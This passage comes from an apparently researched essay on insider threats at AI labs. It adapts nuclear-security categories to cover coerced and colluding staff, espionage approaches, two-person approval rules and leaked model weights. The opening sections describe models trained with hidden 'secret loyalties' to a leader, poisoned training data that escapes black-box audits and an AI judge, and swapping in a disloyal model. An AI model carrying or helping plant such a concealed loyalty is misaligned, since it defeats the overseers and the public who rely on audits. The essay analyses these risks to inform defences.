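*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased models, adds a reason why this could threaten a government. Coups have traditionally needed many human conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but a small group with highly advanced AI could need far fewer. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a critical essay on an earlier report by Davidson and colleagues, summarises their related argument that AI workforces could be loyal only to an institution's leaders. A leader might train away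 a model's reluctance to follow orders that a human employee could resign over.

There are good reasons for doubt. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the models of the time could not scheme on someone's behalf, though they thought models might soon be able to. They also rated nation-states a more likely source of such attacks than insiders. They cited Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous, but those companies deceived investors, customers or regulators, which is very different from seizing political power. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars contained software that hid their normal emissions by reducing them during official tests.

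An executive would also need help, because few could build a hidden loyalty alone. Researchers skilled enough to make one survive testing would probably understand what they were making. The executive could disguise part of the work as ordinary training, or recruit one or two people who already have access to the data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that junior researchers and engineers are also a risk themselves, since they handle training data and weights and attract less attention than executives. Needing human help is a real obstacle today, but it will become a smaller one if labs let AI agents do more of the training.

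Testing the finished model may not reveal the loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports experiments on specially trained models of three sizes. Auditors who could examine only the models' behaviour rarely found the loyalty, though knowing whom the model favoured helped somewhat. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples. That may not hold for every method, because Banerjee and Aarne describe another experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned data despite knowing exactly how the attack worked.

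Someone could also train a disloyal model separately and swap it for the real one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend digital signatures on each saved version, so staff can verify that the model in use is the one the lab trained. This defence, like a record of the training data, depends on who controls it. If the chief executive can order the security team to sign the substitute, the compromised model will have a valid signature.

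The IAEA expected that an insider could hold any rank, but its scheme assumes a legitimate operator whose interests the insider betrays. When the insider leads the organisation, it is hard to distinguish betraying it from making a decision on its behalf. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity helps because it rules out changes that are "secret or unauthorized". A chief executive can authorise almost anything, so whether a change was kept secret from the board, the customers and the state is a better test than whether it was authorised.

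A leader who did this would count as an active non-violent insider, but the IAEA's assumption about identification would be little use. Identification deters people when someone else can dismiss or prosecute them. A leader might control the board, and the law is uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has yet tested whether the main American computer crime statute covers employees who subvert a model through their authorised access.

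Outside oversight is the natural remedy, but it carries its own risk. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggested that politicians who feared a coup might install their own allies to supervise the labs. The reader raised this cynical view without endorsing it, but *The Coup That Arrived Early* raises a similar worry that institutions may reproduce the danger they are supposed to prevent. Dividing oversight among bodies that answer to different people, such as a board committee, a regulator and independent assessors, would make it harder to capture, but would also give more people insider access to the lab.

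## Coerced and violent insiders: the filming of a Belgian nuclear official

Peter Williams stole Trenchant's exploits voluntarily, for money. But an employee who doesn't want to harm anyone may still help a thief who threatens their family. Nuclear officials took that possibility seriously because of a 2015 case in Belgium, although no threat ever became known.

### The camera in the bushes

Somebody hid a small video camera in bushes outside the home of a senior official at SCK CEN, Belgium's nuclear research centre in Mol, and recorded about ten hours of the official and his family coming and going. Police found the film on 30 November 2015 while searching a house rented by Mohamed Bakkali, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A terrorist group's plot to create a radioactive dirty bomb*. Prosecutors had charged Bakkali over the attacks in Paris that killed 130 people earlier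 that month.

Investigators could not tell at first where the film had been shot. VRT NWS reported in *Terrorist suspects filmed nuclear exec's home* that a bus driving past the camera helped them identify the place, and that someone had tried to destroy the footage. A nearby surveillance camera had recorded two men collecting the hidden camera at night and driving away with their headlights off. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote in *Belgium Highlights the Nuclear Terrorism Threat and Security Measures to Stop it* that Belgian authorities believed the men were Ibrahim and Khalid el-Bakraoui, who later took part in the Brussels suicide bombings of March 2016.

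The nuclear regulator's spokeswoman, Nele Scheerlinck, said the group might have wanted to kidnap the official or a relative and force him to hand over radioactive material. VRT NWS called him the centre's director, while the Center for Public Integrity described him as a senior researcher with broad access to sensitive areas. Either post would have made him worth coercing. Scheerlinck added that her colleagues thought such a plan would have failed because the material was tightly controlled.

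Bunn considered kidnapping an obvious possibility but wrote that nobody yet knew what the filming was for. He doubted that the group wanted material for a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives, because hospitals and factories hold suitable material that is much easier to steal. He worried more about the centre's highly enriched uranium, which was enough for several nuclear bombs. A Belgian newspaper suggested that the target was a power station, but VRT NWS found no evidence for that.

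### What Belgium changed

The government sent 140 soldiers to sensitive nuclear sites in 2016, according to The Brussels Times' *Army called in to protect Belgian nuclear plant*. Soldiers helped guard nuclear sites until the end of 2022 and returned in July 2025, according to Belgian Defence's *Guarding nuclear sites*. SCK CEN closed the road through its site to anyone without a badge. After the Brussels bombings, the authorities also sent non-essential staff away from nuclear sites to reduce the number of potential insiders.

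Belgium also removed some workers it no longer trusted; Downes and Salisbury put the number at 11. Scheerlinck said that several people had lost or been denied access because they showed signs of extremism. She said this had happened since Ilyass Boughalab died in Syria. Boughalab was a contractor who had inspected welds at Doel before leaving to fight for the Islamic State. The government wrote in its *National Progress Report* to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit that it was revising its design basis threat and considering how to strengthen vetting.

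Belgium took these measures in response to the film, the sabotage at Doel 4 and the Brussels bombings. Most would do little if an official were coerced. Soldiers at the gate would probably admit a man with a valid badge, even if kidnappers were holding his daughter. Sending non-essential staff away helps more, because it leaves fewer people worth coercing. Police protection at home would have been the most direct response, but officials declined to say whether the man who was filmed received any.

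### A motive that fits every category

Coercion, one of the five insider motives the IAEA lists, can produce any category of insider, even a violent one if kidnappers order an official to attack a guard. A coerced official may also cooperate reluctantly, doing as little as he can and hoping that somebody notices.

The IAEA's assumption that active non-violent insiders avoid identification fits coerced insiders poorly. A parent who believes that refusing will get their child killed is unlikely to be deterred by a camera. Detection could still help, because a coerced insider may want to be found. A lab could give staff a discreet way to signal that they are acting under duress, though this would not help against a willing thief.

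Screening is also weak against coercion. Background checks look for debts, grudges and extreme views, but an employee whose family is threatened may have none of these. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) illustrates this with a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland. The Northern Bank needed two managers to open its vault, so thieves took two managers' families hostage and left with £26 million.

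Bunn also cites a 2014 study by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which examined major thefts from guarded sites and transports outside the nuclear industry. Coerced insiders were "by far the most common type" of insider in its database. That is a good reason to plan for coercion, but the finding may not apply to AI labs. The thieves in the study took valuables worth millions, which a gang can seize in one night and sell, whereas a thief at an AI lab may want a file that takes far longer to copy.

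### Blackmail, relatives, seduction and duress

Blackmailers threaten to reveal something the victim wants to hide. In the RAND study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as part of a wider threat they call extortion, which covers physical, legal and financial harm. They note that adversaries often create their own leverage by persuading someone to break a rule that seems trivial, then revealing that the breach was serious and threatening to report it. A lab can weaken this threat by making it safe to confess early, because a blackmailer has much more leverage if the first small mistake would end an employee's career.

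A government can coerce an employee by threatening relatives abroad even if the employee has made no mistake. The relatives may live under that government, so they cannot go to their own police. The pressure can last for years, and the employee may see no way to end it except by complying. An American lab can do little to protect someone's parents in another country, but it can put the employee in touch with the authorities. If the employee agrees, it can also move him or her away from the information the other government wants, without loss of pay.

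RAND describes agents who start long romantic or sexual relationships to gain information and regular access to people who have it. Such a relationship becomes coercive when the partner, or whoever sent the partner, threatens to expose it or to use what a researcher has already disclosed. Without such a threat, a researcher who talks about work with the partner may be an unwitting insider, and one who knowingly passes on secrets out of affection is a willing passive insider.

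Immediate physical duress leaves employees the least time to seek help, and the victims at the Northern Bank had no time to consult a security adviser. The best protection is a system in which no single employee can quickly hand over what the attacker wants. AI labs can protect model weights this way, since approvals and limits on outgoing data would slow the theft. These controls offer almost no protection for algorithmic insights, which a frightened researcher can explain at home.

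### The evidence on AI staff

No confirmed case of a coerced AI lab employee is public. RAND's study lists extortion and seduction among its 44 attack vectors, but it supports them with the history of espionage and RAND's 2024 report, not with cases of coercion at a lab. It argues that AI researchers would be convenient targets for seduction because they form a fairly small community and meet at conferences. That is plausible, but it only suggests that attackers would have the opportunity, not that they have used it.

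RAND also describes organisational leverage, in which an adversary coerces or fools a whole company. An investor or donor might offer money that looks innocent and later use the company's dependence on it to force access. The employee who then opens the account or sends the file is following an approved instruction, so they are not an insider adversary. A lab would have to look for this threat in its contracts and list of shareholders, which a personnel security team has little reason to check.

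The evidence of attempted seduction is more recent. An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman approached him at a gym in New York in 2026, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). A member of that team estimated that such suspected incidents had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate, without totals, of suspected rather than confirmed incidents, and some of the increase may reflect better reporting by staff who had heard the warnings.

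The most prominent suspected case concerns Jensen Huang, co-founder of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that he admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies the allegation, Huang has said he does not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board does not think that anyone compromised company secrets. Neither Ma nor IANS reports that anyone threatened him, so this is not a known case of coercion even if the officials are right.

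Labs are preparing for such approaches. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relying on the Wall Street Journal, described counterintelligence training at OpenAI that October. Trainers told a story about Russian agents who sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. The article also describes rules at leading labs about privacy screens on public transport and wiping whiteboards. It gets Alfozan's name wrong, so its details deserve some caution, but IANS separately reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to staff during 2026, which included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars.

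The labs are also hiring more people for counterintelligence. According to the workforce data that Ma cites, Anthropic recruited 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025, and OpenAI recruited 22, compared with nine. Some of OpenAI's recruits reportedly came from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). After Alfozan's arrest, the FBI's director called the protection of frontier AI a top counterintelligence priority. The president had already told agencies in a June memorandum to help willing AI companies vet their staff.

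Well-informed people expect pressure on AI staff, but this evidence doesn't show how often it happens. The lack of public reports is weak evidence either way, because a coerced employee has strong reasons to tell nobody, and a lab that learned of a case might keep it quiet to protect the employee's family. But security teams and the firms that advise them benefit when the threat seems frightening.

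### Suspicion by nationality

Two days after the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, an American conservative site published Sexton's *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026). The title extends suspicion from one man, who has pleaded not guilty, to every foreign employee in the industry. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* had already described concerns about xenophobia in sensitive technology jobs and noted that a large proportion of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent.

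The suspicion has some basis, because some governments can reach their own citizens' relatives more easily than other people's. A lab that ignored this would leave those employees without help. But while this helps identify who might become a victim, it is very weak evidence about any individual. If one in every 1,000 employees from some country were under pressure from its government, a lab that refused to hire from that country would turn away 999 honest people for each coerced one it avoided. Its other employees could still be coerced through their families or secrets.

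Nationality is also a poor guide to who has betrayed an employer. Bunn gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attacks in Tokyo. It recruited thousands of people in Japan, including dozens of serving or retired police and military personnel, whom a rule against foreigners would not have excluded.

Suspicion harms security as well as the people suspected. An engineer whose brother has received a threatening visit abroad needs to tell somebody at work, but may keep quiet if doing so could mean losing access or a visa. The government making the threat wants the engineer to stay silent. Resentment is also a risk. Bunn cites a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 per cent of the cases followed a negative event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute, and argues that unhappy employees are less likely to report anything odd.

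Employers can suspect a whole group for reasons other than nationality. IANS reports that some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Such a rule would penalise people for fitting a stereotype of the target, and it would miss married staff, who may have more to fear from exposure. A lab can instead base controls on the access each job gives and apply them to everyone in that job. It can offer confidential help to anyone with relatives at risk, whatever their nationality, and investigate when someone's conduct gives it reason to. Belgium said it excluded workers for showing signs of extremism, which is a vague criterion but at least concerns behaviour.

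### What force would gain

Nuclear planners include the active violent insider because a uranium thief has to get the material past guards and barriers, and force can defeat both. A violent insider starts inside some of those barriers and has the advantage of surprise. Bunn points out that one such person might disable several guards who expected no threat from a colleague. Guards themselves can be the greatest danger, since they have weapons and know the defences. In one database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts, although the figure does not show how many of them used violence.

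Force would gain an insider much less at an AI lab's office than at a nuclear site. An employee who overpowered a receptionist would be no closer to the model weights, which sit on remote systems behind logins and approvals. The attack would also bring police and give the lab a reason to cut off the employee's accounts. An employee with enough access to copy the weights would do better to copy them quietly. One without that access would have to force a colleague to help, which would make the colleague a coerced insider, so a single attack can involve both violent and coerced insiders.

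A data centre is closer to a nuclear plant because it contains something physical to seize or wreck. A violent insider might destroy chips or damage the power or cooling supply, which could interrupt a training run or a public service. The lab would probably have other copies of the model, so it would mainly lose time and equipment. Stealing storage hardware would be of limited use if the lab had encrypted the weights and kept the keys elsewhere.

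Tighter digital security may make force somewhat more attractive. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that OpenAI requires fingerprint scans in some areas and keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. This isolation blocks remote thieves, so anyone who wants what is on those computers has to get into the room or reach a person who can enter it.

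There appears to be no public case of a frontier lab's employee using force to steal from the lab or sabotage it. Violent insiders still belong in a lab's threat description, mainly for data centres and armed guards, but defending against them deserves less money than defending against quiet copying or tampering. Violence by an angry employee against colleagues is a separate danger that every large employer faces, and it mainly threatens people's lives.

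### Violence from outsiders

As far as anyone has shown, the threats and attacks on AI companies in 2025 and 2026 came from outsiders. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack employees at its San Francisco offices, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). The man had links to the protest group StopAI. The group said it had warned AI companies that he might be dangerous but knew of no specific threat, according to a statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

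On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then allegedly struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document listing names and addresses of AI executives and investors, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

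Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. PetaPixel's *Tech Executives Are Hiring Security as Backlash Toward AI Gets Violent* (2026) reports that, around the time of the attack, another man got into Anthropic's headquarters with an envelope that had an executive's name on it and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed".

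Supporters of AI outside the labs have faced violence too. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reported that somebody fired 13 shots through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, compares the April attacks with earlier violence against people associated with a hated technology. In that pattern, attackers choose targets for their visible role in the technology, and they need no access, authority or inside knowledge.

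A lab that counted these incidents as evidence of violent insiders would spend money on the wrong defences. Watching employees more closely would not have stopped a stranger with a petrol bomb, but stronger doors, trained guards and protection for executives' homes might have. Insiders could still help an attacker by revealing where a colleague lives or when a building is busy. South African officials suspect that insiders gave information to the armed intruders who got through an electric fence at the Pelindaba nuclear site in 2007 and shot a worker. Those insiders would be classed as passive, even though the raid was violent.

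Outsiders could also use violence to coerce insiders. Nobody has alleged that Moreno-Gama wanted an employee to hand anything over, but his alleged list of names and addresses would have been just as useful to someone who did. The Belgian official's family was watched at home, far from the guards at his workplace. Labs that pay for security at a chief executive's home may also need to provide some security at the homes of lesser-known people with access to the weights.

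## Colluding insiders and the two-person rule

The gang that robbed the Northern Bank got past its two-manager rule by taking both managers' families hostage. A two-person rule fails if the same group controls both people, whether by threats, money or friendship. Security planners therefore have to decide whether to defend against one insider or several working together.

### One insider or several

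If a planner assumes only one insider, a second employee in the room acts as a guard. If two employees may be colluding, the second could be an accomplice, so the planner also needs something like a third person, a camera that another team monitors, or a limit that no two employees can lift. Each addition costs money and slows honest staff. The planner also has to cap the number of colluders assumed, because no defence would work if everyone at a plant were part of the plot.

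Bunn wrote in 2017 that many countries, including the United States, designed their nuclear security mainly to cope with a single insider. He also cites a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that have plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in which most respondents did not consider several insiders a credible threat in their own country.

Two reasonable arguments support planning this way. If disloyalty is rare and one person's disloyalty is unrelated to another's, a lab or plant will seldom have disloyal people in the right two jobs. Anyone who tries to recruit a colleague also risks being reported.

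Collusion is also hard to test for. According to paragraph 5.18 of the IAEA's guide, it is difficult to write enough scenarios because evaluators would have to consider many combinations of insiders with different access, authority and knowledge. If colluders can share a job, the nine lab jobs graded earlier make 45 possible pairs and 165 possible groups of three. An evaluator would then have to consider what each pair or group might steal or sabotage.

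The IAEA suggests instead evaluating the measures that help prevent collusion, such as surveillance and compartmentalisation. This is a sensible shortcut, because an evaluator can check whether a lab separates two duties without guessing which employees might conspire. But the IAEA describes compartmentalisation as dividing areas, duties, time and information so that one insider is unlikely to be able to complete a malicious act. Confirming that a lab does this shows that a thief would need a partner, but doesn't show how hard it would be to find one.

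The main reason to plan for groups of insiders comes from thefts outside the nuclear field. Bunn cites a study of major non-nuclear thefts in which somewhat more cases involved multiple insiders than a single one. In 2016, for example, Chinese prosecutors charged two employees of the Agricultural Bank of China in Beijing with stealing bills of exchange worth 3.9 billion yuan, then almost $600 million. The pair had reportedly planned to invest the proceeds and return the money before anyone noticed, but the stock market fell.

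The study covers major thefts, so it does not show that groups attempt theft more often than individuals do. If a bank's defences stop most lone thieves, groups will commit a large share of the thefts that succeed. This should not reassure a nuclear planner much, because groups would also be the main remaining problem at a plant that has dealt well with lone insiders.

There is also some evidence of collusion at nuclear sites. In 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service announced that it had foiled a conspiracy by insiders to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a site in the Chelyabinsk region. Bunn thinks more than one insider probably helped the intruders at Pelindaba in South Africa. He concludes that nuclear security systems should have at least some ability to cope with several insiders, which is a modest requirement given these cases.

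### Watching and approving

The IAEA's version of the two-person rule requires both people to have a clear view of each other and of the nuclear material. Each also needs enough training to recognise when the other is doing something wrong, and a way to report it in time for others to prevent a theft.

At AI labs, the second person usually approves a request, as at Anthropic and OpenAI for access to model weights. The approver reads a justification, but the requester may then work alone, with only logs and automatic limits instead of a colleague watching. Approval can stop a request that looks wrong, but it does little to stop an employee who gives a good reason and then does something else.

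The IAEA warns that the rule works only if the two people don't become complacent, for example through long friendship. It recommends that managers change the pairs whenever possible and investigate any attempt to get around the rule. A friend may help an insider without meaning any harm, as the colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge may have done. Changing the pairs could be difficult at an AI lab if only three or four people understand a piece of training software well enough to check each other's work.

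### Two employees at Twitter

Saudi Arabia allegedly had two sources inside Twitter (now X) in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed media partnerships for the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors charged both men in November 2019 with acting as unregistered Saudi agents, alleging that they had given Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the government. Prosecutors also charged a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, whom they did not describe as a Twitter employee.

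Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that the information included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help locate a user. An AI lab's records could be just as dangerous to a dissident, since people tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent. His Saudi contact, whom the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals described as a close associate of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, gave him an expensive watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

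The appeals court upheld Abouammo's convictions in December 2024 but threw out his sentence of three and a half years because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously found that prosecutors should not have tried him in California on one charge, falsifying an invoice he had made at home in Seattle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). That ruling did not concern his conviction as a foreign agent. Alzabarah does not appear to have stood trial, so the charges against him remain allegations.

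The two jobs were useful to a foreign government in different ways. A partnerships manager's work includes dealing with prominent people in his region, so a Saudi official could approach Abouammo without arousing suspicion. An engineer has less reason to meet officials but often has wider technical access. Both men allegedly relied on access to user records, and neither needed authority over other staff.

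Public accounts of the case describe two employees serving the same government, but not a joint plan. They do not report that either man approved the other's searches or covered them up. Abouammo was convicted of conspiracy to commit fraud, but the other party to the agreement could have been his Saudi contact. Each man would therefore be an example of an insider colluding with an outsider, with no proof that the two colluded with each other.

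This difference affects which defences would have worked. If each man was looking up records alone, requiring a colleague's approval could have made this harder. But anyone handling both men could have told one to approve the other's requests, and Twitter would have treated the two as independent even though they had the same sponsor. A state that recruits several employees can therefore defeat a two-person rule even if the employees have never discussed the plan, or don't know about each other until they are needed.

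### Three engineers and their employers

In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted three engineers in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The charges are conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The secrets mainly concerned the security of phone processors, not AI models.

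Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March, and a judge released all three on bond, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*. No trial or verdict has been reported since, so the conduct described below is alleged.

According to the Department of Justice's indictment, Samaneh Ghandali worked on chip security at Google and sent more than 300 files to a messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023, in channels named after each of the three. Soroor Ghandali, a Google intern for about three months in 2022, sent more than 35. The secrets they took included design specifications and analyses of how someone might attack Google's chips.

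Khosravi applied to Google more than 40 times without success. He worked instead for a company that the indictment does not name. Courthouse News identifies it as Qualcomm, a chip designer. Investigators found traces of Google's files on his work laptop, and Google files on the laptop from Soroor Ghandali's next employer. Prosecutors also say that on the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, about 24 photographs of his work screen were taken with Samaneh Ghandali's phone. Some of these were opened in Iran on a laptop of hers. The specific acts alleged in Iran concern Qualcomm's secrets, although the announcement of the charges gave Google more prominence.

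If the allegations are true, the three worked together: they shared channels, and files from one person's employer ended up on another's work computer. This is much stronger evidence of cooperation than anything public about the two Twitter employees. But the indictment's account of the thefts names no government or other sponsor, and the trade secret charges do not require one. Travelling to Iran with the files does not show that anyone there had asked for them.

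The three also show that whether someone is an insider depends on the organisation. Khosravi never worked at Google, so he was an outsider there, and Samaneh Ghandali was an outsider at Qualcomm. Neither company's own records covered the whole alleged scheme. Google detected Soroor Ghandali's copying in June 2022, a year before it detected her sister's. The indictment does not reveal whether Google considered the connection between them at the time.

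A rule requiring a second person's approval might not have stopped them. Each allegedly took files they could already open at work, and prosecutors do not allege that one sister approved the other's access. They allegedly worked together to share the files afterwards, which no approval rule covers.

Samaneh Ghandali had recommended both relatives to Google for jobs. Employees often make such recommendations, and nearly all the people they recommend are honest, but two employees who already know each other well are not fully independent checks on each other. A lab can bar spouses and relatives from approving each other's requests without suspecting any of them. It should apply the same rule to close friends and former business partners, though it is less likely to know about those relationships.

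### An invented example

The lab and numbers in this example are invented. Forty employees may request an export of model weights, ten others may approve it, and five more administer the approval system. Each person has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal in a given year, independently of everyone else, though nobody knows the true figure at any real lab.

Each employee has a 99.9% chance of being loyal, so the chance that all 40 requesters are loyal is 0.999^40, or about 96.1%. That leaves a 3.9% chance that at least one is disloyal. The same method gives 1.0% for the ten approvers and 0.5% for the five administrators.

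If the lab let any requester export the weights alone, the chance that somebody was in a position to steal them this way would be 3.9%. With the two-person rule, the thief also needs a disloyal approver. Because the two groups are independent, the chance that both exist is 3.9% multiplied by 1.0%, or about 0.04%, which is a hundredth of the chance without the rule.

But a disloyal administrator who can change the approval system does not need a second person's approval. The 0.5% chance that such an administrator exists is about 13 times the chance that a disloyal requester and a disloyal approver both exist.

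Now suppose that a disloyal requester can recruit a loyal approver one time in ten. The approver has a 1.0% chance of already being disloyal and, in the other 99.0% of cases, a 10% chance of being recruited, for a total of 10.9%. Multiplying this by the 3.9% chance of a disloyal requester gives about 0.4%, roughly 11 times the original figure.

| Who could export the weights | Calculation | Chance in a year |
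|---|---|---|
| A requester alone, if the lab had no two-person rule | 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ | 3.9% |
| A requester and an approver who are independently disloyal | 3.9% × 1.0% | 0.04% |
| A requester who can recruit an approver one time in ten | 3.9% × 10.9% | 0.4% |
| An administrator who can change the approval system | 1 − 0.999⁵ | 0.5% |

The value of the two-person rule depends on whether the two people are independent and on who can change the rule. Money, friendship, a shared sponsor or threats to both their families can make the second person much less independent than they appear on the organisation chart.

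Carelessness has much the same effect. If honest approvers accept one bad request in ten without reading it properly, a disloyal requester will again succeed about 0.4% of the time, without conspiring with anyone. The requester may also be able to try again with a different approver. The IAEA recommends reviewing all access requests, including denied ones, which would help a lab notice someone who keeps asking.

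The lab can also use these numbers to judge which improvements are worth making. If it required a second approver, a theft would need a disloyal requester and two disloyal approvers, and the chance of all three would be about 0.0002%. But the second approver would add almost no protection while one administrator could still bypass the approvers. If every change to the approval system required two administrators, the chance that both were disloyal would be about 0.001%. The system could also choose the approver at random. A requester who had only one attempt would then have a 0.1% chance of drawing a disloyal approver, which reduces the original 0.04% to about 0.004%.

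All these figures measure how often disloyal people would be in a position to act, not how often they would steal. A disloyal requester and a disloyal approver might never find each other, and limits on outgoing data could stop them if they did. Nine approvers in ten refuse to be recruited, and any of them might report the attempt. How much this helps the lab depends on whether staff feel safe reporting a colleague who may turn out to be innocent.

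This comparison doesn't depend much on the choice of 0.1%. If disloyalty is rarer than that, a disloyal administrator becomes even more likely relative to an independent disloyal pair, because the chance of two disloyal people falls faster than the chance of one. A disloyal requester and approver would be more likely than a disloyal administrator only if nearly 2% of these employees turned disloyal every year.

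### Which pairs of jobs matter most

An organisation separates duties so that no single person can complete a harmful act. The most dangerous pairs of employees are those whose combined duties would let them complete one together.

At an AI lab, the pair that deserves the most attention is probably an infrastructure administrator, who can change who has access, and a security engineer who controls the logs and can alter the record of what happened. Sending a second copy of the logs to another team protects the lab from a dishonest administrator, unless someone on that team is helping. Much of the nuclear scheme depends on insiders fearing identification, and this pair could remove that fear. The two often work together, especially during emergencies, so they may know each other well.

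The IAEA advises nuclear operators to protect the systems that grant access permissions and the equipment that makes badges, as well as the material itself. For an AI lab, this would mean treating the approval software as a target too. Administrators who can change that software should not be able to approve their own changes, and their managers should not be able to waive this rule in a hurry.

The next kind of pair is someone who may request the weights, such as a pretraining researcher or ML platform engineer, and someone who may approve the request. The invented lab has 400 such pairs, far more than it has administrators. But both names would be in the record, which should deter most people who do not plan to flee.

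For sabotage, the important pair is an ML platform engineer and the colleague who reviews the engineer's code. Code review is more vulnerable to complacency than the review of requests for weights, because engineers do it constantly and often for people on their own team. A lab could require a reviewer from another team for the few parts of the training software where a hidden change would do the most damage. The outside reviewer would understand the code less well but be more independent.

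An internal investigator can be a useful partner for almost any other insider. Bunn describes a policeman in the Aum Shinrikyo cult who asked to join the unit investigating the cult's sarin attacks, apparently to leak information about the inquiry or misdirect it. Prosecutors never charged him with leaking. The IAEA recommends that nuclear plants design their responses assuming that one of the responders could be an adversary. An AI lab could follow this advice by giving two investigators from different departments access to the evidence in a serious case.

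Executives matter less as members of a pair, because a manager may be able to direct staff who don't know they are helping.

Two researchers can be dangerous together even if they share no approval duties. If a lab has divided a training method between two projects, a researcher from one and a researcher from the other may together know enough to explain the whole method to a competitor. A two-person rule does not apply because they can talk without anyone's approval. Two researchers from the same project would add little to each other's knowledge.

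A lab could apply the IAEA's advice on collusion by working out, for each asset, the smallest number of employees who could together steal or alter it. It would not need to predict who those employees might be or why they would do it. For the weights in the invented lab, the number is one, and adding approvers would not raise it, because a single administrator can change the approval system.

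## The cases compared: which category fits which job

Most insiders in the public cases seem to have acted alone, and they usually took documents or code, or interfered with a system. Model weights have leaked too, but apparently not through the staff of the lab that trained the model.

### Two leaked models and an accidental release

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. The next month somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop. The leaker does not appear to have been publicly identified. The obvious suspect is an approved researcher, who could also have given the file to a friend who posted it, or lost it to a hacker. Any approved researcher who leaked the weights on purpose was an insider, because Meta had authorised them to have the file.

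A model called Miqu appeared online early in 2024. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. Mensch described Miqu as an old model in quantised form, which stores the weights less precisely to make the file smaller. VentureBeat still described it as nearing the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The leak supports RAND's warning that a thief may need only a smaller, cruder copy of the weights.

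In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. Days earlier it had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic called the code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Whoever prepared the release resembles an unwitting insider, except that no adversary is known to have exploited them.

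### The main cases side by side

In the last column, "proved" means a court has established the facts, and "admitted" means the person has acknowledged them. "Alleged" covers charges and claims that no court has tested. "Company account" means the facts come mainly from the company concerned.

| Case and job | Attributes used | Target | Category | Alone or with others | Outside sponsor | How it came to light | Status of the facts |
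|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doel 4: unknown person | Access, knowledge | Turbine | Active non-violent, if an insider | Unknown | Unknown | Turbine lost its oil | Sabotage suspected, culprit unknown |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI: safety staff | Access, knowledge | Sensitive information | None shown | Not stated | None alleged | Company investigation | Company account, disputed |
| Ding, Google: platform engineer | Access, knowledge | Design documents | Active non-violent | Alone in the copying | None proved | Monitoring, then news of a conference talk | Theft proved, appeal pending |
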